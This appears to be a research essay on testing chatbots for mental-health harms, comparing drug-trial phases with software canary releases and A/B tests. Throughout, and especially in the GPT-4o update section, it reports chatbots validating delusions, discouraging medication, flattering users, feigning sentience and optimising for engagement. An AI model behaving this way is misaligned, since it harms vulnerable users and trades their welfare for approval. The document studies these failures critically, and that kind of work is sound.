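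A study of psychiatric patients says that its figure of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania. Any resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the study's figure is a share of patients over more than three years, including people who may never have used a chatbot.

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search covering nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. This rate is about five times as high as in the other search, but the Danish researchers also counted suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other problems. Notes about such harm became more frequent over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, and also thinks many cases went undetected.

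Individual case reports give more detail, but the cases often have more than one possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had induced his psychosis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Over three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, confusion and total insomnia when she arrived at hospital.

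The main rival explanation is reverse causation, in which people who are already becoming ill use chatbots more. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less, has more ideas and wants to talk about them, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Heavy use would then be an early symptom. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider this plausible. They also consider it plausible that illness drives the use and the use then worsens the illness.

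Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose notes mentioned harmless chatbot use. Chatbots may be most dangerous when an illness is just beginning, or doctors may ask more questions about the preceding weeks when a psychosis is new, and so hear about chatbots more often.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations:

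- **The order of events.** Morrin and colleagues propose that patients donate transcripts, with consent, for linking to their health records. If sleep and beliefs were normal until weeks of agreeable replies, reverse causation would be less likely. This is hard to establish, because early symptoms can precede a diagnosis by months.
- **Random assignment.** Researchers could give people at raised risk either a standard or a less agreeable chatbot, under clinical supervision, so that illness does not decide who uses which. If 20 per cent relapsed within six months on one version and 15 per cent on the other, about 900 people per group would be enough to detect it.
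- **Sudden changes.** When a company makes its model more agreeable overnight, users have not chosen the change. A rise in psychiatric admissions among existing users, with no rise among similar non-users, would be hard to explain by illness driving use.

Chatbots probably worsen some existing delusions. Case transcripts show chatbots endorsing delusional beliefs, and the proposed mechanism is credible. It is much less certain whether chatbots start delusions in healthy people. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it does not assume a cause.

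### People the test excluded

Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial were about 40 years old on average, and nearly half had full-time jobs. Even with millions of similar participants, researchers would learn little about the effects on 14-year-olds or people with schizophrenia.

Suppose a chatbot causes a relapse in 1 in 50 people who have had a psychotic episode, and that such people make up 1 per cent of users. The overall rate is then 1 in 5,000, so a test open to all users needs about 15,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such relapse. A test that recruits only people with a past episode needs about 150, and a test that excludes them can't detect these relapses, however many people take part.

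Recruiting by diagnosis would still miss people who haven't been diagnosed yet, such as the 17 Vanderbilt patients in their first episode. Asking about past psychiatric medication might reach many of them, since 25 of the 28 patients had taken it before.

### Combinations of features

Combining memory with an agreeable tone may be dangerous in a chatbot, because memory could carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory and saw the chatbot as slightly more like a friend, but memory had no effect on most outcomes. Four weeks of short conversations with mostly healthy adults may be too mild a test, so the risk to people with delusions is still unknown.

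Another pair of features did increase dependency. Warm versions added one person with the dependency pattern for every 23 users, and so did emotional topics compared with political ones. Together they added one for every 11, close to the 1 in 11.5 expected from adding the separate effects. The features therefore don't seem to have made each other worse, and a company that tested them one at a time could have predicted the total.

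Harm is harder to detect when it comes from an interaction, where two features together cause harm that neither causes alone. Testing for an interaction means splitting users into four groups (neither feature, each one alone, and both). With groups of equal size, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from one feature. This is practical for a pair of features the company already suspects. But ten optional features make 45 pairs, and users will try some combinations that nobody thought to test.

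### One model for everyone

If a therapist gives bad advice for a week, a few dozen patients hear it, but when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, the change reached users everywhere.

Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that harms 1 user in 10,000. On a service with a billion users, each update would harm 1,000 people on average. But 99 updates in 100 would harm nobody, and the other would harm 100,000 people within days of each other. If each user instead faced an independent one-in-a-million risk, the average would be the same and the total would nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, so crisis lines could plan for it.

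A test of the bad version on 30,000 people would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one victim, so it could reveal the fault without a billion users if someone recorded the outcome. It would not show the effect of many cases at once, because 30,000 testers are too few to overload a crisis line.

A good record with past updates offers limited reassurance. Each update counts as only one trial when estimating how often updates go wrong, even though it may have reached a billion people. After 20 updates without trouble, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Changing supplier may not help much, since Au Yeung and colleagues find sycophancy in models from all the leading companies.

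### Harms that show only in a population

Some harms are too small to notice in any one person. If AI use raised everyone's loneliness by the 0.10 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues measured, and loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent. That is about 6,000 more very lonely people per million users, though nobody could tell which people they were. A randomised comparison with about 1,600 people per group could still detect the shift, so this harm could be found before general release.

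Reduced use of professional care is harder to detect. A person who talks to a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor has no adverse event to report, and may feel better for a while. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* warns that chatbots may delay professional help, and recommends that researchers record treatment as an outcome alongside symptoms. There is little data on this so far. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had seen a physician about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots. This suggests that chatbots aren't simply replacing professional care, but it doesn't show what those young people would have done without a chatbot.

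A trial could measure the direct effect. If 10 per cent of users would normally seek care within six months and a new version reduces that to 9.5 per cent, the company needs about 55,000 people per group, six months of follow-up and access to health records to detect the difference.

A trial that randomises individuals would miss effects that spread between people. If chatbots become the usual place to take a problem, friends may stop suggesting a doctor, and clinics may close for lack of patients. People in the comparison group would lose that advice and those clinics too, so the two groups would look alike while both got worse. Because this kind of harm appears only when many people use the chatbot, researchers would have to compare whole regions or countries that received it at different times, which is possible only if the company does not release it everywhere at once.

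## Clinical trial phases applied to chatbots

To find harms that are rare, slow to appear or confined to certain patients, drug companies run a sequence of trials, each designed to answer a different question. They need outside permission to start each new trial. A chatbot company could copy the sequence, but it would have to decide what to increase from one trial to the next and finish the trials before the product changed too much for the results to apply.

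### What each phase asks

| Phase | Main question | Usual number of people | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Acceptable side effects at a useful dose |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | Enough benefit to justify a large trial |
| 3 | Is it better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | 300 to 3,000 patients | A regulator decides that the benefits outweigh the risks and approves the drug |
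| 4 | What happens in ordinary use? | Several thousand or more | There is no next phase, but the regulator can add warnings or withdraw approval |

An ethics committee must approve each trial, and in the United States the FDA can block or halt it. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market, so passing one phase doesn't guarantee passing the next.

A large chatbot company could easily match these numbers of people. Matching the months of follow-up would be harder, and the company usually has no outsider who can block a rollout. Even the full sequence of phases misses rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug in phase 3 and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which is one reason for phase 4.

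### The 3+3 rule

Phase 1 trials usually start with a low dose and raise it in steps. Many cancer trials have used the 3+3 rule to decide when to go up:

1. Doctors give three patients the same dose and watch for serious side effects of a kind they defined in advance.
2. If no patient has one, the next group gets a higher dose. If two or three patients have one, the doctors stop raising the dose.
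3. If exactly one patient has one, three more patients get the same dose. The doctors go up only if all three of these avoid serious side effects.

If the true rate of serious side effects at a dose is p, the chance of moving to a higher one is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one is, multiplied by the chance that the next three are all unharmed. For a dose that seriously harms 30 per cent of patients, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494, or about a 49 per cent chance of passing. The chance is 91 per cent if the true rate of serious harm is 10 per cent, and 17 per cent if it is 50 per cent.

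Cancer doctors accept these odds because their patients are often dying and have few other options. The rule as it stands would be nearly useless for a chatbot, because if a version seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000, the rule would stop its expansion only about once in 80,000 attempts. It would still be useful to write down the event, the number of users and the consequence before seeing any results, as the doctors do for their patients.

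The rule also assumes that harm becomes more common as the dose rises, and that it appears before the next people are exposed.

### TGN1412

In March 2006, a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. Its developers hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by acting on immune cells. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated.

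Staff dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug in their blood before anyone could see how the first would react. Within about 90 minutes of their doses, they developed symptoms such as severe headache, fever and pain. Their immune systems had released large amounts of inflammatory chemicals, and within a day all six were in intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers.

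If the staff had waited a few hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have spared the other five. A British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended dosing one person at a time in such trials and observing each before dosing the next. European regulators adopted staggered dosing in their guidance the following year.

The equivalent for a chatbot company is to make each stage last longer than the harm takes to appear. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured rose mostly in the fourth week, so a company that expanded a warmer chatbot from 1 to 10 per cent of users after three days would do so before it could see most of that rise.

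Giving TGN1412 to one person first would have revealed the danger because the drug harmed everyone who took it, but this approach would not reliably detect rare harms, however long the company waited before adding more people.

Chatbot companies often test new versions on simulated users. This is a reasonable way to find obvious faults, but simulated users, like monkeys in drug tests, can differ from real people in ways that matter for safety.

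### What "dose" means for a chatbot

The most obvious measure of dose is minutes of use. In Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues' *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), three successive groups, 125 people in all, used an early version of a wellness chatbot for about 60 minutes a week over two weeks. A company could limit one group to 60 minutes a week and the next to 120, but people who reached the limit could open a different chatbot, and the limit might cut someone off in a crisis. Harm also may not rise steadily with minutes, because one reply that congratulates a man for stopping his lithium could do more damage than a month of small talk.

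Memory is easier to control. A company could start with a chatbot that forgets each conversation, then let it remember the past week's conversations, and finally all of them. But even a chatbot with no memory limit will have little stored after its first week with a user, so a short trial would not test the effects of a large memory.

A company can also gradually give the chatbot more freedom in how it replies. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues) reports a trial that randomly assigned 160 adults to one of two versions of Woebot, a purpose-built chatbot. One version followed rules and the other used a language model within narrow limits. Software checked every message first, and messages that suggested self-harm never reached the model. Other developers have gone further, allowing open conversation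 but keeping scripted replies for dangerous topics. It is hard to start a general-purpose chatbot with such tight restrictions, because people use it for its open replies.

The last part of the dose is how far the chatbot operates without human review. A clinician could read every reply at first, then only conversations that software flags, and eventually none. This part can be increased in steps more safely than the others, because the company can run the software while clinicians still read everything and count what it misses. If it misses too much, clinicians continue to read every reply.

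A trial should make one change at a time. If a company gives its chatbot a longer memory and removes the clinicians in the same week, it will not know which change caused a problem.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a purpose-built therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. When they tested it, its dose was high by most of these measures. Users could talk to it as much as they liked, it drew on earlier conversations, and it wrote its own replies, but clinicians supervised every reply.

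*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through Meta advertisements. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

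The trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its results therefore provide little evidence about the people most at risk, whether or not excluding them was ethical.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by 51 per cent on average, anxiety by 31 per cent and concerns about weight and body image by 19 per cent. All three groups of users improved more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks.

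The 51 per cent figure compares Therabot users with themselves before the trial, and people often join trials when they feel worst, so some would have improved anyway. Comparing them with the waiting-list group accounts for that, but people in that group received no attention, no daily prompts and no reason to expect to feel better. So the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's replies from the effect of having something to talk to each day. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active treatment.

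Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. At the same rate, a service with a million users would need about 264,000 interventions over a similar period.

About 100 people used Therabot and sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. If the team had tested 1,000 typical replies beforehand, it would probably have found no such errors. Yet if each error happened to a different person, the errors affected about one user in eight.

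The 51 per cent result therefore applies to Therabot and its staff together. A company that removed the staff and advertised that result would be selling an untested treatment. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, also said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, and Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, was surprised that people treated it almost like a friend. A strong bond is usually considered a good sign in therapy, but with a chatbot that is available all night, it could also be the start of emotional reliance. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether it is.

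The Therabot trial was the size of a phase 2 trial. Therabot was still in beta testing in July 2026, and further trials were finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

### Other trials

Results pooled across trials are much weaker than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. Symptoms of depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more with the AI than without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), but a stricter statistical method widened the interval to include zero. For anxiety, the difference was 0.14 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

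The reviewers judged 14 of the 20 trials to be at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few followed people for more than three months. One longer trial gave new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot for a year and found no reduction in anxiety or depression, as Yesil reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026).

In a 12-week trial among distressed university students, a conversational AI platform was associated with lower anxiety scores than face-to-face group therapy, a demanding comparison, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a chatbot is safe for a student who becomes suicidal.

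Many developers have not reached the stage of testing for benefit. Flathers, Cipriani and Torous (2026), in *Cloze*, cite a review of chatbot studies published between 2020 and 2024, in which only 16 per cent of the studies using large language models tested whether the chatbot improved patients' health.

### How trials report adverse events

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built generative chatbots. None defined what would count as an adverse event, and only two, the Therabot and Woebot trials, had a formal process for monitoring them. In most of the others, no human watched conversations as they happened.

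Without a shared definition of an adverse event, people can count the events in the same trial differently. The review counts Therabot's unsuitable replies, which led to 13 interventions, as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot used with group therapy, says that the Therabot trial had none. Someone who also counted every safety concern could reach a total of 28. A regulator could not use such totals to compare two chatbots unless both companies had used the same definition.

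Investigators also need to count both unsuitable replies and adverse events, because a user can ignore bad advice or attempt suicide after a month of faultless replies. They need to record what happened to the user after each unsuitable reply.

The Woebot trial shows that a clean safety record can be weak evidence of safety. Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no broken safety rules. Afterwards, the team read all 2,207 generated replies and again found no broken rules. It did find four undesirable replies, including one to a hungover user that associated drinking too much with "having a good time and creating memories". There were no serious adverse events, but the trial lasted two weeks, only 81 people used the generative version, and it excluded anyone with recent suicidal plans or attempts. Even with no serious adverse events among 81 people, the true rate could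 be as high as 3.7 per cent.

Poor reporting of adverse events predates generative AI. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions for young people monitored and reported on adverse events and harms?* covers 37 studies published between 2019 and 2024, only 12 of which described how they assessed adverse events.

### Phases for AI in hospitals

You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed a version of the four phases for hospitals and other health systems in 2025. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe it as follows:

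- **Phase 1, safety.** The hospital runs the AI on old records, or on current ones in "silent mode", where neither clinicians nor patients see the output.
- **Phase 2, efficacy.** The AI processes live data, still mostly in the background, while the hospital checks its accuracy and fairness and decides who would act on its output.
- **Phase 3, effectiveness.** Several departments use it, and the hospital compares the results with ordinary care.
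- **Phase 4, monitoring.** The hospital watches for declining performance and harm, and removes the AI if it no longer helps.

Silent mode works well for software that predicts which patients will need a bed, because the predictions can be stored and checked once the outcome is known, but it works less well for a chatbot. A new version could draft replies to messages that people had sent to the old one, and clinicians could compare the two sets of replies. But each user would go on to answer the old version's reply, so the test would not show how a conversation with the new version would develop.

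The scheme also relies on a clinician to review the AI's output before it affects the patient. In one of its examples, software drafts medical notes and a doctor edits them before they enter the record. Most people who ask ChatGPT for help have no doctor checking its answers.

### Dynamic Contextual Certification

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, designed their scheme for patients who talk to a chatbot directly. They start from the fact that a reply suited to most people may be dangerous for someone who is ill. If a user writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do, going to the police is sensible advice, but it may strengthen his delusion if he has paranoid schizophrenia.

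More training data would help, they argue, but could not cover every patient's circumstances. Their proposal, Dynamic Contextual Certification, therefore approves a chatbot for a particular use, in a particular group, under particular supervision:

1. Clinicians closely supervise a pilot in a low-risk setting, such as support for people with mild depression. The aim is to find where the chatbot starts to fail as well as where it works.
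2. The developer tests it in similar groups, for example moving from people with depression to people who have both depression and anxiety. A good result in mild anxiety would not permit use in psychosis.
3. Wider use can begin, including direct access for the public, but only in the settings that have passed, and with records that allow investigators to trace failures.
4. Monitoring continues. A substantial update or a new group of users triggers another evaluation, and evidence of harm can reverse an approval.

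This scheme is closer to a staged rollout for vulnerable users than the hospital scheme is, because each step changes who is exposed, much as a drug company might test a medicine in adults before children. But Garcia and colleagues give no group sizes and no failure rates that would block the next step, so two certifiers could follow the scheme and reach opposite decisions. They also leave open how to evaluate and correct a model after it fails.

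The scheme would also need a way to detect when a user, like the 38-year-old woman who became manic, no longer belonged to the group the chatbot was approved for.

### The model changes during the trial

One objection is that a trial's results will be out of date by the time they appear. Campellone and colleagues enrolled people in October 2023 and used the language model text-davinci-003. OpenAI had already retired the model when the results came out in 2025, and Woebot also withdrew its consumer app that year. Therabot's trial used Falcon and Llama 2, model families from 2023.

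A developer can freeze the model for the length of the trial, which is practical for a purpose-built chatbot running on a model whose files the developer holds. However, participants would have to keep using a version with known faults, or the developer would have to fix them and accept that the later results describe a different product. Flathers and colleagues built Cloze, a research platform, to make such changes visible. It records the model version, instructions and time for every message, and it can run models on an institution's own computers.

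Freezing is less realistic for ChatGPT. Garcia and colleagues would require a new evaluation after a "substantive" update, but someone has to decide which updates qualify. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering revised an existing model, so a company that ran trials only on new models would have released it without a trial.

It is better to test different things at different speeds. Some faults, such as failing to recognise a suicidal message, are specific to one version, and prepared conversations can reveal many of them within hours. Other harms come from features that persist across versions. Kirk and colleagues' result on warmth and dependency, for example, remains useful to any company that wants to make a chatbot warmer. A year-long trial of memory would also be useful, even if the underlying model changed twice during it, provided that both groups received the same updates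 and only one had memory.

The objection is a convincing argument against running a full phase 3 trial for every update, but a weak one against running a short test for every update and a long trial for each feature that companies plan to keep.

### General-purpose chatbots are already in use

The other objection is that the phases come too late. A drug company can withhold a drug until it has been tested, but anyone turned away from a chatbot trial can use ChatGPT instead. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with mental health conditions, in which nearly half of those who used language models had used them for psychological support. Slow trials of purpose-built chatbots might leave more people using products that weren't designed to provide that support.

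Garcia and colleagues answer the related complaint that caution delays access to help. They point out that about 23 per cent of Americans have some form of mental illness, though they accept that not all of these people would misread a chatbot in dangerous ways. They argue that even if few would, the harm could be severe enough to justify caution, and that a scandal could make patients distrust medicine for years. The argument about severity is sound, but it doesn't help people who use ChatGPT while they wait for something safer.

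The harm done by delaying a chatbot's release depends on how well it works. If Therabot's 51 per cent were the effect of a chatbot by itself, keeping such a product from the public would do serious harm. If the pooled figure of 0.21 standard deviations is closer to the true effect, people lose much less by waiting, and the case for studying harms first is stronger.

Existing use also changes what a trial should compare. About 80 per cent of participants in the Woebot trial had used AI before it began, so a control group without a chatbot may be hard to maintain and no longer represents what people would otherwise do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessments alone. Comparing the two chatbots is right for someone choosing between a purpose-built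 chatbot and the one already on their phone, but a trial with about 60 people per group can reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more.

A chatbot's wide use doesn't make the next change to it safe. A drug's maker needs evidence before selling it for children, even if doctors have prescribed it to adults for years. OpenAI can't now run a phase 1 trial of the 2022 version of ChatGPT, but it can delay the wide release of a longer memory or a warmer voice until a small group has used it for long enough.

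## Canary releases and A/B tests in software

Large software companies already give most changes to a small group of users first, but they usually wait minutes or days before expanding, rather than months. Multi-phase clinical trials inspired the gradual rollouts that many firms now use, according to *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023), but software companies mostly left out the long follow-up.

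### How a canary release works

The name comes from the caged birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, describes a procedure that runs roughly like this:

1. The company sends a small share of traffic, say 5 per cent, to the new version. This is the canary.
2. The remaining traffic stays on the old version and serves as the control group.
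3. Monitoring software compares the two over the same period on a few measures, such as failed requests and response times.
4. If the canary does clearly worse, the company pauses the rollout and returns those users to the old version. Otherwise it sends the new version to a larger share.

The old and new versions have to be compared over the same period because usage changes with time. Google warns that if a company replaces the old version on a Monday and compares before with after, it may be comparing a weekend with a working day. With a chatbot, exam season or Christmas could change how many users are in distress, whichever version they use.

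In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20 per cent of requests. If 5 per cent of traffic goes to it, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point. The small share of traffic limits the damage but also makes the fault hard to see on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to plot each version separately.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated system at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and marks each one pass or fail. The system needs at least five minutes of data.

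An A/B test makes the same kind of comparison, with users assigned at random, to find out whether a new version is better. It usually runs for a week or two. Companies also choose guardrail metrics, which must not get worse even if the main goal improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rule behind Spotify's recommendations. At least one success metric must improve, and the test must show that no guardrail metric has fallen by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

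If δ is the true change in a guardrail metric and m is the margin, the new version passes only if the test rules out δ ≤ −m. Suppose 92 per cent of a chatbot's replies about medication meet clinicians' standards, and the margin is 1 percentage point. A small test finds a fall of 0.2 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 1.1. An ordinary test would show no significant difference, and a hurried team might launch on that basis. Under Spotify's rule the version fails, because a fall of more than 1 point is still possible.

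### From 1 per cent to everyone

A typical rollout might go from 1 per cent of users to 10, 50 and then 100. LinkedIn's standard steps are 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018, *SQR*). The steps below 50 per cent limit the damage if something is wrong. The 50 per cent step is for measurement, because a comparison is most precise when the groups are the same size. If a share q of users has the new version, the variance of the result is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), so the typical error at 1 per cent is about five times the error at 50 per cent. LinkedIn advises staying at 50 per cent for at least a week.

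LinkedIn's rule for the early steps is more permissive than Spotify's. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the software recommends expanding the rollout. It also accepts up to a 20 per cent chance of passing a change that is too risky, on the grounds that LinkedIn can find and stop bad changes quickly. That is reasonable for a new font colour, but not for a chatbot change that could cause emotional reliance, which can take weeks to show.

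Microsoft also changes who gets the new version at each step. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) recommends releasing to groups in the following order, with a randomised comparison inside each group.

| Group | Number of users | Usual length | What permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no guardrail metric worsens by more than about 10% |
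| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same limit on guardrail metrics, and no fall in use |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature's own metrics improve and no others worsen |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | The main metrics improve, sometimes with a trade-off |

If a key metric worsens dramatically, Microsoft's system can shut the rollout down without waiting for a person.

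### What the method catches

Canary releases are well suited to catching crashes and errors, which are frequent, appear quickly and are logged automatically. If a chatbot handles 100,000 messages a minute and the new version fails on a fifth of them, a canary release to 5 per cent of traffic produces 1,000 failures in the first minute, which the company can detect without waiting for complaints. A sudden drop in use takes longer to appear, but it also shows up in the company's existing records. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*).

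A chatbot reply that congratulates a man on stopping his lithium would pass these checks, because it arrives on time, the server records a successful request, and the man may well keep talking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to everyone, even though it had both A/B tests and expert testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

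After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

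The finished model did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

According to the New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times republished, OpenAI A/B tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and one that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

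Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the model's sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI's managers put good metrics ahead of a professional hunch when they launched the model.

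- **Thursday 24 April.** The rollout began.
- **Friday 25 April.** It reached everyone. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of complaints and monitoring, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
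- **Monday 28 April.** It began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The rollback was fast, but it restored a late-March version that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also seems to have considered too sycophantic. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT that way. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

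A test that only compares a new version with the current one can miss a gradual change. If each update makes a chatbot 1 per cent more sycophantic and the guardrail allows a 1 per cent increase, ten updates can all pass and leave the chatbot about 10 per cent more sycophantic. Google also recommends absolute limits. For sycophancy, the limit could be a maximum score on a fixed set of test conversations.

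### A metric that rewarded the harm

OpenAI's A/B test correctly showed that users liked HH. But the company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on such ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used it. As a result, a fault that came from pleasing people too much was bound to look like an improvement.

Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote in a blog post that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers. That is fair, but it would be hard to block every release over a vague sense that something is off. OpenAI also needed a measure of sycophancy that did not depend on whether users enjoyed it.

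A case at Meta shows how a separate measure can help. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained it using another model that predicts which replies people will prefer. For version 12, that predictor favoured the new replies to users' prompts 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range. But in a seven-day A/B test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The test exposed the problem because it measured what people actually did.

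Meta's main A/B tests would not have caught a version that raised engagement by harming people, because higher engagement was the goal. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement, and the largest gain in engagement depth was 19.4 per cent. Meta ran separate safety checks, but the main A/B results could not show whether the extra conversation was good for users.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), another Meta study, describes a tool that predicts A/B results from whether a user comes back within six hours. The paper notes that this cannot distinguish someone who returned because the assistant was useful from someone who returned because it was not, and that "engagement is not user welfare". By this measure, the 38-year-old woman who was writing to a chatbot after midnight as her mania developed would have improved the score.

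Some harmful behaviour is associated with longer conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to be longer when the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This does not prove that romance kept people talking, because people who were already attached may have talked both longer and more romantically. But a company that selects chatbot versions by conversation length could end up favouring those that express romantic interest and misrepresent their sentience.

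If OpenAI had rolled out HH more slowly but used the same metrics, it would probably still have approved HH at every step. The slower rollout would have reduced the damage, though, because users' complaints could have reached OpenAI while most people had the old version. Instead, the complaints came after everyone had the new one.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add a voluntary "alpha" stage in some cases, and improve its A/B tests. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer a choice of default personalities.

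At least two of these promises led to visible changes. OpenAI published results from a sycophancy test when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by that autumn users could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o and more likely to push back, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

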